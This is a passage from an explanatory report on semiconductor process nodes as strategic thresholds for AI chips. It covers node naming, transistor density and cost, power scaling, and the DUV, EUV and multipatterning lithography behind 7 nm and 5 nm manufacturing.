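# Semiconductor process nodes as strategic thresholds for AI accelerators, military systems and telecommunications

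## What is a process node, and what do the nanometre figures mean?

A process node is a generation of technology for manufacturing computer chips. Chipmakers name each generation by a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre), although the figure no longer measures any part of the chip. Recent names are 28, 22 or 20, 16 or 14, 10, 7, 5, 3 and 2. A smaller figure means a newer generation, which usually fits more circuitry into the same area of silicon and uses less energy per operation.

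Governments nevertheless treat some of these figures as strategic thresholds. Nearly all the leading chips for artificial intelligence come from the 7 nm generation or later, which very few companies can manufacture, and the best-known threshold in United States export controls is "16/14 nanometres". How meaningful such a threshold is depends first on what physically changes from one node to the next.

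### From transistor to finished chip

A transistor is an electrical switch. Current flows from one terminal, the source, to another, the drain, through a strip of silicon called the channel. A third terminal, the gate, sits against the channel, and its voltage controls whether current can flow. Four transistors can form a NAND circuit, a basic logic element whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. A logic chip computes by combining millions or billions of transistors into circuits like this. Qualcomm's Snapdragon 855, a phone processor, has about 6.7 billion transistors in a package 8.5 mm on a side, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm*.

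Factories, or "fabs", build chips on wafers, thin discs of extremely pure silicon that are usually 300 mm across. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the basic cycle. The fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, washes away part of the coating and etches the material underneath. Repeating this cycle over hundreds of steps forms the transistors and then the layers of metal wiring above them. A saw then cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies, each of which is one chip. Dust, a faulty machine or a small misalignment can ruin a die, and the share of dies that work is called the yield. Since the fab processes the whole wafer at once, smaller transistors give it either more chips per wafer or more computing power on each chip.

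Few firms do all of this. Nvidia and AMD design chips but own no fabs. Foundries manufacture chips that other companies have designed. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), and China's leading one is SMIC. Other companies test the dies and package them, which means enclosing each die and adding its external connections. Intel and Samsung design and manufacture their own chips, and also manufacture chips for others.

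A chip design is tied to one factory process. A foundry gives its customers a design kit with the rules of its process, and engineers lay out the chip to fit those rules, which takes a year or longer for an advanced AI chip. Even two processes from the same foundry with the same number can be incompatible. TSMC's second line of 7 nm technology, N7+, required customers to redo the physical layout of chips they had designed for the first. A designer that loses access to its foundry must therefore find another supplier and redo the layout for that supplier's process.

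### How the name came apart from the measurement

For about three decades, the figure described two real dimensions. One was the gate length, the distance across the gate from source to drain. The other was the half-pitch, half the distance from the start of one metal wire to the start of the next. The journalist Samuel Moore writes in *The Node Is Nonsense* that the two stayed roughly equal through the 1970s and 1980s and that the node took its number from them. Each generation cut both by about 30 per cent, which roughly halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and doubled the number per chip. The industry calls this pace Moore's Law, after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore.

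In the mid-1990s chipmakers began to shorten the gate faster than other features, because a shorter gate switches faster. Intel's 250 nm process of 1997 had 200 nm gates, according to WikiChip's *Technology Node*, and by the 130 nm node the gates measured only 70 nm, so the node names of those years overstated gate length. Intel reached 25 nm gates at its 45 nm node, found that shortening them further made the transistor worse, and made them slightly longer again after the 32 nm node. The node names nevertheless kept falling by the old factor of 0.7. At Intel's 22 nm node, in 2011, the gate was 26 nm long, the half-pitch was 40 nm and the narrowest part of the transistor was 8 nm wide, so the name matched none of these dimensions. In a 7 nm transistor the gate is about 15 nm long, as IEEE Spectrum's *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology* notes.

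The nanometre figure had come to imply a certain density, but companies did not always deliver it. IEEE Spectrum (2013) reported that a coming generation of foundry chips would be no denser than the 20 nm generation before it. Mark Bohr, in *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, complained that some companies kept advancing the names with little or no gain in density. Bohr had an interest in the matter because he worked for Intel, whose names at the time made its technology look a generation older than comparable technology from its rivals. In July 2021 Intel renamed one of its own processes, without altering the process itself, to match the conventions of TSMC and Samsung. The process was already in volume production as 10 nm Enhanced SuperFin and became "Intel 7", as Tom's Hardware's *Intel Process Roadmap Through 2025* reported at the time.

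### Pitch and density

Engineers compare processes using other measures. Gate pitch is the smallest distance from one transistor's gate to the next. Metal pitch is the smallest distance from one wire to the next in the dense wiring just above the transistors. Multiplying the two gives a fair estimate of the smallest area a transistor can occupy.

Transistor density, in millions per square millimetre, goes further, because it also captures how cleverly the designers arrange transistors into standard building blocks, or cells. Bohr's formula takes two common cells, the NAND circuit and a larger one, the scan flip-flop, which stores a single bit:

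density = 0.6 × (transistors in NAND cell ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in flip-flop cell ÷ its area)

The weights reflect the mix of small and large cells in a typical design. The following example uses figures from Angstronomics' independent analysis, *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*. In Intel's 10 nm process, the cells stand in rows 272 nm tall, and the gate pitch is 54 nm. The NAND cell has 4 transistors and is three gate pitches wide, giving about 91 million transistors per square millimetre. The flip-flop has 32 transistors and is nineteen gate pitches wide, giving about 115 million. The weighted sum is 100.3 million. Intel engineer Kaizad Mistry (2017) gave the company's figure as 100.8 million in a presentation, and TechInsights' *Intel 10nm Logic Process Analysis* (2018) reported the same value for a chip from a Lenovo laptop.

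The same arithmetic for TSMC's 7 nm process gives 90.6 million. Intel's "10 nm" was thus about a tenth denser than TSMC's "7 nm".

| Process | Gate pitch (nm) | Metal pitch (nm) | Density (million transistors per mm²) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 14 nm | 70 | 52 | 37.5 | Mistry |
| TSMC 10 nm | 66 | 42 | – | WikiChip Fuse |
| Intel 10 nm | 54 | 36 | 100.8 | Mistry |
| TSMC 7 nm | 57 | 40 | 91.2 | WikiChip Fuse |
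| Samsung 7 nm | 54 | 36 | – | WikiChip |
| Intel 4 | 50 | 30 | 123.4 | WikiChip |
| TSMC 5 nm | 51 | 28 | 137.6 | Angstronomics |

Intel's and TSMC's 10 nm processes differ more from each other than Intel's 10 nm process does from TSMC's 7 nm process. At 10 nm, TSMC's smallest transistor needs about 43 per cent more area than Intel's, calculated by multiplying the pitches.

Density figures can also mislead. A single process offers several kinds of cell, and TSMC's faster 7 nm cells reach only about 65 million transistors per square millimetre, against 91 million for the compact ones. Manufacturers also choose how to measure density. TSMC announced that its 5 nm process was about 1.8 times as dense as its 7 nm process, and for years analysts used that ratio to estimate the 5 nm density at 171 million. When Angstronomics measured the transistors in electron-microscope images of an Apple phone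 processor, it got 137.6 million, or 1.5 times the 7 nm figure. TSMC had based its ratio on a different but legitimate comparison, using the layout of a complete processor core.

Outsiders increasingly have to take such measurements themselves. TSMC presented its 2 nm process at a technical conference in December 2024 in a paper that gave no pitches, as the analyst Scotten Jones (2025) complained in *IEDM 2025*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared*, TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to analyse them, puts that process at 313 million transistors per square millimetre, against 238 million for Intel's 18A (short for 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nm) and 231 million for Samsung's 2 nm. Intel's process has the smallest nanometre figure of the three but is much less dense than TSMC's, though Jones expects it to be the fastest.

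Engineers have proposed alternatives to the marketing names for nodes, but none has replaced them. The IRDS, the industry's planning body, conceded in *More Moore* (2016) that manufacturers had no consensus on naming, and it labelled its forecasts by pitch. Its chairman later suggested a code made up of gate pitch, metal pitch and number of transistor layers, which would make the 5 nm node G48M36T1. A group of academics preferred to rate whole systems by the density of their logic, their memory and the connections between the two. Michael Mayberry, then Intel's technology chief, told Moore that no single number could capture how good a node is.

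### Planar, FinFET and gate-all-around transistors

The shape of the transistor has changed twice, and these changes are easier to define than the nanometre figures. For decades chipmakers built planar transistors, in which the channel lies flat in the surface of the silicon and the gate sits on top, controlling it from one side only. As gates got shorter, the source and drain came so close together that the drain's electric field reached under the gate, and some current kept flowing through the deeper silicon when the transistor was meant to be off. This leakage is negligible in one transistor, but across billions it drains batteries and heats the chip, and by the early 2000s processors were already limited by how much heat they could shed.

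New materials delayed the redesign but did not stop current leaking through the silicon below the gate. Intel (2021) says it adopted strained silicon at 90 nm. This is a crystal under mechanical stress, in which charge moves faster at a lower voltage. At 45 nm Intel introduced a new insulator under the gate, which blocks leakage through the gate itself.

In a FinFET, the channel rises from the silicon as a thin fin, and the gate wraps over three sides of it. No part of the fin is far from the gate, so the transistor turns off properly. The fin also carries more current for the area it occupies, because current flows along both sides and the top. The effective width of the channel is therefore twice the fin's height plus its thickness. In TSMC's 7 nm process, a fin is 52 nm tall and 6 nm thick, so its effective channel width is 110 nm, although the fins are only 30 nm apart.

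Intel adopted the FinFET in 2011, at 22 nm. The foundries kept planar transistors through 20 nm and switched at the next generation, which TSMC called 16 nm and Samsung called 14 nm. Both companies made Apple's A9 phone processor, and Jones reports that the two versions performed identically, which is a good reason to write "16/14" as a single node. The switch added little density (Angstronomics describes TSMC's first FinFET process as only slightly denser than the planar one before it), but it gave the foundries a transistor they could keep shrinking. This change in transistor shape is the physical basis for the 16/14 nm line in export controls.

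At around 3 nm, the fin design also reaches its limit because the fin can hardly get thinner. Gate-all-around transistors replace the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets. The gate surrounds each sheet completely, which improves control and further reduces leakage. Samsung adopted this design first, in 2022, and Intel and TSMC followed in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*.

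### Accelerators, memory and packaging

An AI accelerator is a logic chip designed for matrix arithmetic, the many parallel multiplications and additions that make up most of the work of training and running AI models. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as hardware for drawing images and remain fairly general. Google's Tensor Processing Units are more specialised, with circuits customised for matrix arithmetic. IAPS estimates that Nvidia shipped between 1.5 and 2 million of its H100 accelerators in 2024. Real chips rarely reach the headline density of their node. TSMC makes the H100 on a 5 nm-class process, but Angstronomics estimates that the chip averages only about 92 million transistors per square millimetre.

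High-bandwidth memory (HBM) exists because an accelerator can compute only as fast as data reaches it. Computers usually use DRAM as their working memory. Each DRAM cell has one transistor and one capacitor, which holds a bit as electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the chip must keep refreshing it. HBM stacks several DRAM dies and connects them with vertical wires through the silicon. The stack sits right beside the processor, where thousands of short connections can run between them. An H100 has room for six stacks, and most versions use five.

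Advanced packaging joins these pieces so closely that they work almost as one chip. TSMC's version, CoWoS, places the processor and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon dense with wiring. Other methods connect neighbouring dies with a small silicon bridge or stack one die directly on another. Packaging also lets a designer divide a large chip into smaller "chiplets", which improves yield, and use the newest node only for the chiplets that need it and cheaper nodes for the rest. A "5 nm" product may therefore contain silicon from several nodes.

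### Chips that follow other scales

All of this concerns logic chips, which made up 44 per cent of the chip industry's revenue in 2022, according to Wong and Plummer's *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*. Memory made up another 23 per cent. DRAM makers use their own nanometre labels, which do not correspond to those for logic, and makers of flash storage count stacked layers instead, 176 or 232 in the products Wong and Plummer cite.

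The remaining third of revenue came from sensors, power controllers, and radio transmitters and receivers, which deal with the physical world. Their performance does not follow the nanometre scale. A power chip has to withstand high voltage, and a radio amplifier has to deliver a strong signal at high frequency. The choice of material can matter more for these tasks than the size of the transistor, so manufacturers often replace silicon with gallium nitride, gallium arsenide or silicon carbide. Wong and Plummer warn against treating these products as old logic chips at a lower price. Many come from production lines that began with logic at 28 nm or older, but adapting and qualifying a line for radio, high voltage or radiation takes years of separate engineering. UMC, the Taiwanese foundry that they rank third in the world, has stopped competing at the leading edge and invests in these specialised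 processes at 28 and 40 nm.

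## What does a newer node gain in density, power, speed and cost?

Until the early 2000s, the transistors in each new generation of logic chips were smaller, faster and cheaper, and used less energy. In the newest generations, power still falls by about 30 per cent per node, but density rises more slowly than it did, and the cost of a transistor has probably stopped falling.

### Energy per switch and the end of Dennard scaling

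A transistor's gate, and the wires connected to it, store electric charge in the way a capacitor does. To switch a circuit from 0 to 1, the power supply has to fill this capacitance up to the supply voltage, and the charge drains away when the circuit returns to 0. The energy used in each cycle is roughly

energy = capacitance × voltage²

Smaller transistors and shorter wires have less capacitance, so they need less energy to switch. Voltage has a stronger effect because the energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts the energy to a quarter.

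In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard worked out what would happen if chipmakers shrank a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor, an approach now called Dennard scaling. With the usual factor of 0.7, capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7 of their previous values, so the energy per switch falls to 0.7³, or 0.34. The transistor also switches in 0.7 of the time, and its power (energy divided by time) falls to 0.49. Its area falls to 0.49 too, so power per square millimetre stays constant. A chip with twice as many transistors, all running 1.4 times as fast, therefore gives off no more heat than its predecessor.

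*Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) traces how the industry followed these rules until it no longer could. Supply voltage stayed at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, then fell in step with feature size until the 130 nm generation, and hardly fell after that. The obstacle was the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which a transistor turns on. If the supply voltage falls, the threshold has to fall too, or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor below its threshold still leaks a little current, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold drops, at a rate that depends on temperature and not on the transistor's size. The paper's figures imply that lowering the threshold by about 80 millivolts multiplies the leakage by ten.

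Heat became the main limit on chip design because voltage stopped falling as transistors shrank. At a fixed voltage, shrinking a transistor's dimensions to 0.7 of their previous size cuts the energy per switch only to 0.7 of its previous value, rather than the 0.34 it would reach if voltage fell too. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same area, and they produce 1.4 times as much heat at the old clock speed, or twice as much if the clock speeds up by the earlier factor of 1.4.

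Wires also slow circuits down, because their resistance rises steeply as they get thinner. In 2016 the IRDS forecast that logic circuits would become 22 per cent faster per node if wiring were ignored, but only 9 per cent faster when they had to drive the finest wires. Its target for a new node was a gain of more than 30 per cent.

### From 12 nm to 3 nm

*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives estimates for all four quantities and argues that specialised 12 nm chips can compete with newer ones. In the table, the baseline of 1.00 is TSMC's 12 nm process, a refinement of its 16 nm process. Delay is the time a circuit takes to respond, so a lower figure means a faster chip.

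| Relative to 12 nm | 16 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Power | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Delay | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Wafer price | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Transistor cost | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Suppose a 12 nm chip measures 100 square millimetres and draws 100 watts. The same design at 5 nm would occupy 22 square millimetres and draw 43 watts at the same clock speed. It could instead run almost twice as fast, but that would lose much of the power saving.

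Converting the table's ratios to dollars requires a wafer price from another source. *Apple A13 & Beyond* (Zafar, 2019) reports an estimate by the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) of $12,500 for a 5 nm wafer, which puts a 12 nm wafer at about $5,900. A wafer holds roughly 600 dies the size of the 12 nm die; Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab* gives a count of 586 for dies of 105 square millimetres. Ignoring defects, the 12 nm die costs about $10 and its 5 nm version about $5.

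A designer can also keep the area at 100 square millimetres and fit in about 4.5 times as much circuitry. That chip would draw about 195 watts. Power per square millimetre nearly doubles between 12 nm and 5 nm and triples by 3 nm, whereas under Dennard scaling it would have stayed constant.

The cost row differs from the product of the price and area rows. At 5 nm, 2.11 × 0.22 gives 0.46, against 0.52 in the table. The product is 0.37 at 3 nm, against 0.50, and 0.68 at 7 nm, against 0.62. This is probably because the rows come from different calculations. *Defying Moore* cites scaling equations that Stillmaker and Baas published in 2017 for nodes down to 7 nm, and Zafar's report of the IBS estimates, which concern real and expected Apple phone processors. Those chips go from 7 billion transistors on 83 square millimetres at 7 nm to 10.5 billion on 85 square millimetres at 5 nm. Their density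 therefore rises by a factor of 1.47, which is close to the 1.5 that Angstronomics measured but well below the 1.8 in the area row. IBS also expected slightly fewer working dies per wafer at 5 nm. The cost row is therefore the better guide to what a buyer pays per transistor, and the area row describes an ideal shrink of logic.

### TSMC's published claims

The next table compares TSMC's published figures for each generation with gains calculated by dividing one column of the *Defying Moore* estimates by another. A customer can have either the extra speed TSMC lists at the same power, or the lower power at the same speed. TSMC's figures for 16 to 7 nm come from its website, and its speed and power figures for the later steps come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Reveals 2nm Node*. The 3 nm process is N3E, TSMC's second version.

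| Step | Density, estimate | Density, TSMC | Power, estimate | Power, TSMC | Speed, estimate | Speed, TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 7 nm | 2.9× | 3× | −53% | −55% | +69% | up to +30% |
| 7 to 5 nm | 1.8× | 1.8× | −30% | −30% | +45% | +15% |
| 5 to 3 nm | 1.6× | 1.6× | 0% | −34% | +13% | +18% |

TSMC's claims and the estimates agree closely on density, and on power as far as 5 nm, but they disagree on speed. Compounded from 16 nm to 3 nm, TSMC's claims make a chip about 1.8 times as fast, while the estimates make it 2.8 times as fast. The lower figure is more believable because a foundry has little reason to understate its own progress, so the 5 nm chip in the worked example would probably fall well short of double speed. The estimates seem to understate the power saving at 3 nm, since they show none over 5 nm, while TSMC advertises more than 30 per cent.

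TSMC's 2 nm generation, N2, entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025. TSMC claims 15 per cent more speed or 30 per cent less power than 3 nm, and more than 1.15 times the chip density, in a 2024 conference abstract on its research page, *Logic*. For logic-only designs, the density gain is up to 20 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*. TSMC promises similar gains from its next full generation, A14, due in 2028: up to 15 per cent more speed or 30 per cent less power, and just over 20 per cent more logic density.

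Each generation since 7 nm has cut power use by about 30 per cent, while the gain in logic density has dropped from 1.8 times to 1.2 times, so a company that moves to a new node today gains mostly energy efficiency.

### Why on-chip memory has nearly stopped shrinking

The "chip density" in TSMC's recent claims is lower than its logic density because a chip also contains memory and analog circuits. TSMC calculates it for a chip that is 50 per cent logic, 30 per cent memory and 20 per cent analog, according to Allcom's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node*. If those are shares of area, and only the logic becomes 1.6 times as dense, the whole chip becomes only 1.23 times as dense, compared with TSMC's figure of 1.3 for N3E.

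Static random-access memory (SRAM) sits on the processor die and holds the data that the processor needs immediately. A standard SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. SRAM is much faster than DRAM and doesn't need constant refreshing, but it takes up far more space.

For years SRAM shrank along with logic. In recent generations, however, much of the shrinkage in logic has come from redesigning the cells rather than from finer printing. Logic cells once used several fins per transistor. As the fins became taller and carried more current, designers could remove some and make the cell shorter. Fukuzaki points out in *We will see a clear scaling trend delay in Logic 3nm?* that SRAM cells do not have this option. The densest ones already use a single fin per transistor. Random differences between neighbouring transistors also grow as they shrink, and an SRAM cell holds its bit reliably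 only if its transistors are well matched.

WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that TSMC's smallest SRAM cell measures 0.021 square micrometres at 5 nm and exactly the same in N3E. The first version of the 3 nm process managed 0.0199, a reduction of 5 per cent. To show the effect, WikiChip Fuse took an imaginary chip with 10 billion transistors, 40 per cent of them in SRAM:

| Node | Whole chip (mm²) | SRAM (mm²) | SRAM share of area |
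|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 255 | 45 | 17.6% |
| 5 nm | 56 | 12.58 | 22.5% |
| 3 nm | 44 | 12.58 | nearly 30% |

From 5 nm to 3 nm, logic shrinks by more than a quarter but SRAM does not shrink at all, so customers pay 3 nm prices for memory that is no smaller. This is worst for designs that rely on large amounts of on-chip memory, such as those of some AI start-ups.

SRAM density improves somewhat at 2 nm, but reports differ on why. Before TSMC presented its paper, Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* reported a smaller cell of about 0.0175 square micrometres and a density of 38 megabits per square millimetre. TSMC's abstract confirms the density. Lapedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* later described a memory block that TSMC had shown in more detail, with cells still at 0.021 square micrometres but an overall density about 10 per cent higher. In that block,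 at least, the gain must have come from the circuits around the cells.

### Whether transistors still get cheaper

A wafer costs more at each newer node because it needs more processing steps and more expensive machines. The cost per transistor falls only if density rises faster than the wafer price. *Defying Moore* estimates that this cost fell by 38 per cent from 12 to 7 nm, 16 per cent from 7 to 5 nm and 4 per cent from 5 to 3 nm.

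A gain that small depends on the exact wafer price, which foundries keep secret. The ratios above imply about $15,500 for a 3 nm wafer, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's wafer pricing now $18,000 for a 3nm wafer* reports an analyst's estimate about 16 per cent higher. At that price, if the other figures held, a transistor would cost more at 3 nm than at 5 nm. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that costs stopped falling earlier, after 7 nm. It modelled the 2020 price of a large chip with the same circuitry at each node and got $331 at 16/12 nm, $233 at 7 nm and $238 at 5 nm, though the 5 nm price was inflated because the process was new that year.

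Other judgements about transistor cost vary more widely. Or-Bach quotes Milind Shah of Google, who told a 2023 engineering conference that the cost of a transistor had been flat since 28 nm. Or-Bach, who predicted this in 2014, runs a company that promotes stacking circuits as an alternative to shrinking them. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* said in 2022 that the cost was still falling at 5 nm and even 3 nm, but only for customers who buy wafers in large volumes.

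*Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that the cost per transistor rises at the newest nodes. In its model of a large AI chip, a billion transistors cost about $5.40 to manufacture at 5 nm and about $11 at A16, the 1.6 nm process that TSMC planned to have ready in 2026. One cause is the price of the factory, since capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at 5 nm and costs $28 to 30 billion at 2 nm and A16. Bajarin is more confident of the upward trend than of the exact figures.

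Forecasts of this kind have been wrong before. *Moore's Law at 50* (McLellan, 2016) summarises a talk by Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM, who traced all the charts of rising transistor costs then in circulation to a single IBS report. Yeric argued that forecasters give too much weight to early data from a new process and too little to the improvement that comes with volume. A16 may well become cheaper as volume grows. Even so, none of these estimates shows a large fall in transistor cost after 7 nm. Bajarin argues that AI companies buy the newest chips anyway because they now judge them by computing work per watt and by the revenue a cluster can earn.

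### Design and mask costs

These figures exclude what a company spends before it sells its first chip, including the cost of the masks used to pattern the wafer. A leading-edge chip needs more than 60 patterned layers, each with its own mask, and every new design needs its own set. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of a set at hundreds of thousands of dollars from 90 to 45 nm, over $1 million at 28 nm, over $10 million at 7 nm and towards $40 million at 3 nm. A design error means replacing at least some of the masks. Intel's Ice Lake server processor needed six revisions before it shipped.

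Design costs are harder to estimate. IBS estimated in 2018 that a 5 nm chip would cost $542 million to develop. Shilov reports in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* that IBS's estimate for 2 nm is $725 million, including about $314 million for software and about $154 million for checking the design. These widely quoted estimates assume that a company develops every part of a large chip from scratch. In practice, companies reuse earlier designs and license standard blocks from others.

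The estimates also tend to come down. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* shows that IBS cut its figure for 16/14 nm from about $310 million to $106 million between 2014 and 2018. A similar reduction would bring the estimate for a 5 nm chip to about $280 million. SemiAnalysis worked with several start-ups that brought out 7 nm chips for a total of $50 million to $75 million, including software.

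Even at the lower figures, fixed costs rule out the newest nodes for many products. Suppose the masks for the 5 nm chip in the worked example cost $10 million more than those for the 12 nm version. The smaller die saves about $5, so the company has to sell two million chips to recover the extra mask cost. If it needs only 10,000 chips, that cost adds $1,000 to the price of each. Yeric's charts showed the same effect for whole designs. The cost per transistor kept falling from node to node for a product made in 100 million units, but was much flatter for one made in 300,000. A company with small orders therefore has a reason to move to a newer node only if it needs the lower power or extra density enough to pay for them.

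## Why is each step below 16 nanometres harder to manufacture?

Wafers and masks cost more at each newer node largely because the finest patterns have become too small to print in a single exposure. Below about 20 nm, chipmakers first split these patterns between several exposures and later adopted light of a much shorter wavelength. Both methods are slow and expensive, and each extra step can introduce defects that ruin a chip. Such defects ruin a far larger share of large AI accelerators than of phone processors.

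### How finely light can print

A machine called a scanner prints the pattern by shining light onto the mask and focusing an image a quarter of the mask's size on the wafer's light-sensitive coating. It exposes one rectangle of at most 26 by 33 mm at a time, moving the wafer between exposures until the wafer is full.

Light spreads out when it meets narrow lines on the mask, and finer lines spread it more widely. The optics can form an image only if they catch enough of this spreading light. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light they can gather. The smallest half-pitch that one exposure can print is

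half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the angle of the light and the quality of the coating. When light strikes the mask straight on, the lens must collect the direct beam and the beams that spread to either side of it, and k1 is 0.5. Tilting the light lets the lens form the image from the direct beam and only one side beam, which halves k1 to 0.25. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced scanners, gives this value as the physical limit.

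Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners for fine layers use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. In air, their numerical aperture cannot exceed 1. In 2003 ASML developed immersion lithography, which puts a layer of water between the lens and the wafer and raises the aperture to 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. With k1 at a practical value of about 0.28, the smallest half-pitch a scanner can print in one exposure is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35 = 40 nm, which gives a pitch of 80 nm. The finest wires have a pitch of 52 nm in Intel's 14 nm process and 28 nm in TSMC's 5 nm process.

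Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Standard EUV scanners have a numerical aperture of only 0.33, but the short wavelength more than makes up for it, giving a minimum half-pitch of 0.28 × 13.5 / 0.33 = 11.5 nm. In practice the minimum is nearer 13 nm, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Manufacturing Bits Nov 2*. A 13 nm half-pitch corresponds to a k1 of 0.32 and a pitch of 26 nm.

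EUV first appeared on industry roadmaps in 2001 but had only recently entered volume production when the IRDS (2020) reviewed it. Most materials absorb EUV light, so the scanner needs mirrors in a vacuum instead of lenses. Each mirror has more than 100 layers and is so smooth that, according to ASML, if it were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be a millimetre high. The light comes from tin droplets that a powerful laser turns into plasma.

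Short wavelengths also make printing more random. An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a photon of 193 nm light, so the same energy arrives in about a fourteenth as many photons. With so few photons, chance variation causes identical holes on the mask to print at different sizes and some features to go missing or merge with their neighbours. A fab can reduce these errors by using more light, but each exposure then takes longer. The IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023) projects that the amount of light needed will triple over four nodes.

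### Double and quadruple patterning

A fab can also use immersion scanners to print lines less than 80 nm apart if it builds the layer in several stages. The simplest way is to divide the pattern between two or three masks. The fab prints and etches some of the features, recoats the wafer, and prints the others in the gaps. This works for the small holes that connect transistors to wires, but each exposure must line up with the ones before it.

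For dense parallel lines, fabs prefer a method in which the first set of lines determines the position of the rest. Raley, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking of EUV lithography line/space patterning versus immersion lithography multipatterning schemes*, describe how it turns a pitch of 80 nm into one of 40 nm:

1. The scanner prints lines at a pitch of 80 nm.
2. An etching machine transfers them into the layer below, leaving a row of ridges.
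3. A deposition machine covers the ridges and the gaps with a thin, even film.
4. A second etch, directed straight down, removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides of the ridges.
5. A third etch removes the ridges. Two thin walls remain for each original line, so the pitch is now 40 nm.
6. The walls act as a mask while the fab etches the layer underneath.

Quadruple patterning repeats the process, using the first set of walls as the ridges for a second set. Raley and colleagues started at a pitch of 120 nm and finished at 30 nm. *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes a reduction from 90 nm to 22.5 nm, which produced silicon fins 7 nm wide and 115 nm tall. In both cases the scanner exposed the wafer only once, and deposition and etching cut the pitch to a quarter.

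Small errors in the early steps carry through to the final pattern. Suppose the ridges and the film are both meant to be 20 nm thick, leaving 20 nm gaps. If the ridges come out at 22 nm, the gaps alternate between 22 and 18 nm. Engineers call this pitch walking, and it makes the next etch uneven. Quadruple patterning requires two sets of ridges and films to be accurate. In the fin experiment, the average error was 0.5 nm.

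The method also produces only long parallel lines, so the fab has to use further masks to cut them into the shorter lines a circuit needs. If lines and gaps are both 20 nm wide, the edge of a cut can stray by at most 10 nm before it damages the next line or fails to cut through the intended one. At the 28 nm pitch of TSMC's 5 nm process, the margin is 7 nm. In simulations that the IRDS cites, misalignment between exposures uses up about 40 per cent of the permitted placement error, and rough line edges use up another 25 per cent.

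### Reaching 7 nm and 5 nm without EUV

Raley and colleagues reproduce a 2018 forecast of how foundries would print each critical layer. The first process listed, at 7 nm, uses no EUV. The second, a 5 nm process planned for 2020, uses EUV instead of multiple patterning in three of the five layers.

| Layer | Pitch at 7 nm | Method at 7 nm | Pitch at 5 nm | Method at 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 29–30 nm | Quadruple patterning | 20 nm | Quadruple patterning |
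| Gates | 56–57 nm | Double patterning | 45–50 nm | Double patterning |
| Contacts to transistors | 56–57 nm | Three exposures | 45–50 nm | EUV |
| Finest wires | 40 nm | Double patterning | 26 nm | EUV |
| Connections between wire layers | 60 nm | Three exposures | 38 nm | EUV |

A manufacturer without EUV would have to print those three layers with immersion scanners, which is physically possible. Quadruple patterning can produce wires at a pitch of 28 nm from lines printed 112 nm apart. The ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2.0* (2015), an earlier industry forecast, listed immersion quadruple patterning as an option down to a half-pitch of 11 nm, finer than the 14 nm needed here. The connecting holes are probably harder to print, because at 5 nm they sit closer together than the ones that already took three exposures at 7 nm.

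Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that immersion scanners can make 7 nm and even 5 nm chips, but that 7 nm takes up to 34 patterning steps. China's SMIC, which cannot buy EUV scanners, makes its 7 nm-class chips this way. Raley and colleagues report that the finest wires need three immersion exposures, one for the lines and two for the cuts, but only one EUV exposure.

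Extra exposures also reduce a factory's output. If a process needs twice as many exposures, each scanner can finish only half as many wafers, so the factory has to buy more scanners or sell fewer chips. Each wafer takes longer to pass through the factory, so engineers wait longer to find out whether a correction has worked.

A difference of a few nanometres can require a more complex manufacturing method. Double patterning can reduce an 80 nm wire pitch to 40 nm, but the finest wires in Intel's 10 nm process have a pitch of 36 nm, so Intel needed quadruple patterning. TSMC chose 40 nm for its 7 nm process and could stay with double patterning. Cutress (2026), in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*, blames Intel's years of delay on its reluctance to adopt EUV.

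### High-aperture EUV

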